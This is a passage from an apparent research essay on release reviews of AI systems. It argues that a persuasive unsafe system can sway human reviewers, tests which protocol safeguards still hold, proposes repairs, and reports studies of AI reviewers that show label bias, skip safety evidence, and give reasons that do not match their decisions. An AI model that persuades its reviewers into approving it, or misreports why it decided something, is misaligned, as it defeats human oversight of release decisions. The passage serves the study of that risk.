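| The system's account for all six, when an unsafe system would give the same account | 1 | 50% |

The form looks the same in all four cases, so a board that sees six favourable scores cannot tell whether it should be 98% or 50% sure unless the form also records the source of the evidence for each score.

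Even a small risk of this kind matters. Suppose a review scores a system on six questions. A safe system has an 80% chance of a favourable score on each question, an unsafe one has a 40% chance, and the scores are normally independent. But one unsafe system in ten is so persuasive that it gets favourable scores on all six. Six favourable scores are then only about 2.5 times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one. If the system was equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the review, the chance that it is safe is now 72%. Adding questions would not help, because the persuasive system would get favourable scores on those as well.

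Reviewers can use what a system tells them to decide what to check. If it claims that a test failed because a server crashed, they can look for the crash in the server's records, which count as evidence no matter who suggested checking them. They still need to look for records that the system did not mention, since it may have pointed only to the favourable ones.

### Which parts of a protocol still protect

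Nobody has tested a full protocol against a persuasive system, so the following table is based on how each part works and on the experiments above.

| Part of the protocol | How it can still help | What a persuasive system could still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Variables chosen in advance | The system's arguments cannot remove an awkward question | The choice of questions, if the company asked an AI system to suggest them |
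| Compulsory answers | Reviewers cannot skip a question because the system's account made it seem unimportant | The answer itself, if the account is the only evidence |
| Fixed order | Reviewers can study the logs before they hear the system's explanation | How they interpret the logs, if the explanation comes first |
| Independent scoring | Reviewers do not copy one another | All the reviewers at once, if they read the same account |
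| Delayed overall judgement | Reviewers do not commit themselves publicly after one impressive answer | The impression they form privately |
| Preset decision rule | Nobody can argue for a lower standard after seeing the scores | The scores to which the rule applies |

The preset rule and the choice of variables should hold up best, because people can settle both before the system describes its results. Independent scoring loses the most. Suppose five reviewers vote separately and each is right 70% of the time, so the majority is wrong about 16% of the time. If a persuasive account lowers each reviewer's accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, the average shift in the debate experiment, the majority will be wrong 29% of the time. The panel's error rate nearly doubles, although each reviewer's rises by less than a third.

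The decision rule could adjust for scores that rest on the same evidence. For instance, a company could require at least one source other than the system for every score, or count all the scores that depend on the system's account as a single score. Either rule would sometimes hold back a safe system because the only available evidence was its own explanation.

### Proposed repairs

Reviewers can still be persuaded if they score the logs before they hear from the system, a safeguard that follows the same reasoning as linear sequential unmasking. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, everyone recorded an answer and a confidence rating before the conversation and had to give a reason for their final answer, but many still abandoned correct answers. These steps may reduce persuasion, but the experiments can't show whether they did because no group skipped the first answer.

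The early score would be more useful if a second reviewer did a blind check of any large change to it, as linear sequential unmasking allows. That reviewer would see the new evidence, such as the record of a server crash, but not the system's argument. This version is also untested.

A company could also separate the people who question the system from the people who decide. Questioning is still useful because it can expose contradictions, as it did for some of Recchia and colleagues' participants. But instead of having the decision-makers read the conversation, the questioners could give them a list of claims, each with the log or test that supports or contradicts it.

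Jones and colleagues provide indirect evidence for separating the people who question a system from those who decide on it. An AI adviser persuaded 42% of people in conversation but only 17% when it just stated an answer. The people who saw only the answer were no better at telling true from false. In conversations without feedback, participants who disagreed with the adviser on the first four questions came to accept 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. With bare answers, the figures were 25% and 32%. Decision-makers who receive only a conclusion may therefore be harder to mislead but also harder to correct, so they need the supporting evidence too. No experiment has tested this separation, and questioners who have been persuaded could pass on what they now believe.

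There is better evidence that limiting how much a system may write makes it less persuasive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, limits on length and speed reduced the AI systems' effect by 4.2 points, but the systems were still as persuasive as the coached debaters. Nobody measured whether the limits helped people judge more accurately, and a short answer might leave out a technical detail that reviewers need.

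Training reviewers on past or invented cases with known answers would give them the feedback that release decisions lack. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, feedback clearly reduced trust in a bad adviser. The cases should include systems that give true answers to easy questions but a false answer to an important one, or reviewers might learn to trust a good record too much. It is unknown whether the lesson would carry over to a new system.

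Liu and colleagues suggest that judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before giving a verdict, but they did not test this. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This doesn't show that telling people to focus on physical evidence would help, since the better judges may have done so anyway.

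One experiment could test most of these repairs. Researchers would prepare files on safe and unsafe systems, have an AI system write a defence of each, and randomly assign reviewers to score the systems before reading the defence, after reading it, or without seeing it. Counting both the unsafe systems that reviewers approve and the safe ones they reject would show whether a repair makes reviewers more accurate or only more suspicious.

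### AI systems as reviewers

Companies could have other AI systems do some of the reviewing. An AI reviewer can read every log and has no bonus that depends on the launch, but it may have biases of its own. In Yang's *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), four AI agents analysed made-up data on medicine, elections and military conflict. The numbers stayed the same while the labels changed. In the medical task, the agents had to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer, and the exposure was labelled as alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or "X".

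In all three subjects, the agents answered yes most often when the label matched something they already considered likely. Yang notes that this can be a rational use of prior belief, but counts it as motivated reasoning if the agent also searches for or judges evidence selectively. Some agents ran more analyses or chose different methods depending on the label, most clearly in the medical task, but Yang calls this evidence only suggestive.

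A company that asks an AI reviewer to interpret a set of logs usually does not want the answer to depend on the reviewer's opinion of the company that made the model. It could test for this bias by submitting the same logs under different model names. Yang also found that giving the agents less freedom in how to analyse the data reduced the effect of the labels but did not remove it, which gives some support for using mandatory variables with AI reviewers as well as human ones.

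An AI reviewer may also fail to look at the evidence. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested four models on whether to launch invented systems in fields such as healthcare and cybersecurity. The models could first inspect safety evidence, though doing so often lost them points. When a named report was available, inspection rates ranged from 48% for OpenAI's o3 to 96% for Claude Opus 4.8. The models inspected much more often when the possible harm was severe or when inspecting lost them fewer points.

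The stated probability of a problem had little effect on whether the models inspected. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. If an undetected problem always caused a failure, inspecting would be worth 150 points multiplied by the probability of a problem, which is 15 points at 10% and 105 at 70%. A model trying to earn the most points should therefore give up 60 points to inspect at 70% but not at 10%. Yet raising the probability from 10% to 70% increased inspection by at most 21 percentage points. The models nevertheless justified nearly all their decisions to inspect in terms of expected value, so an AI reviewer's explanation may not reveal what drove its decision.

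In a smaller set of cases, all four models inspected every time when inspection lost them no points and created no further duties. When it lost them 60 points, the rate fell to between 18% and 72%. A company can avoid much of this problem by making inspection compulsory and not penalising the AI reviewer for the time or computing it uses. It would still have to plant problems to check that the reviewer recognises what it finds.
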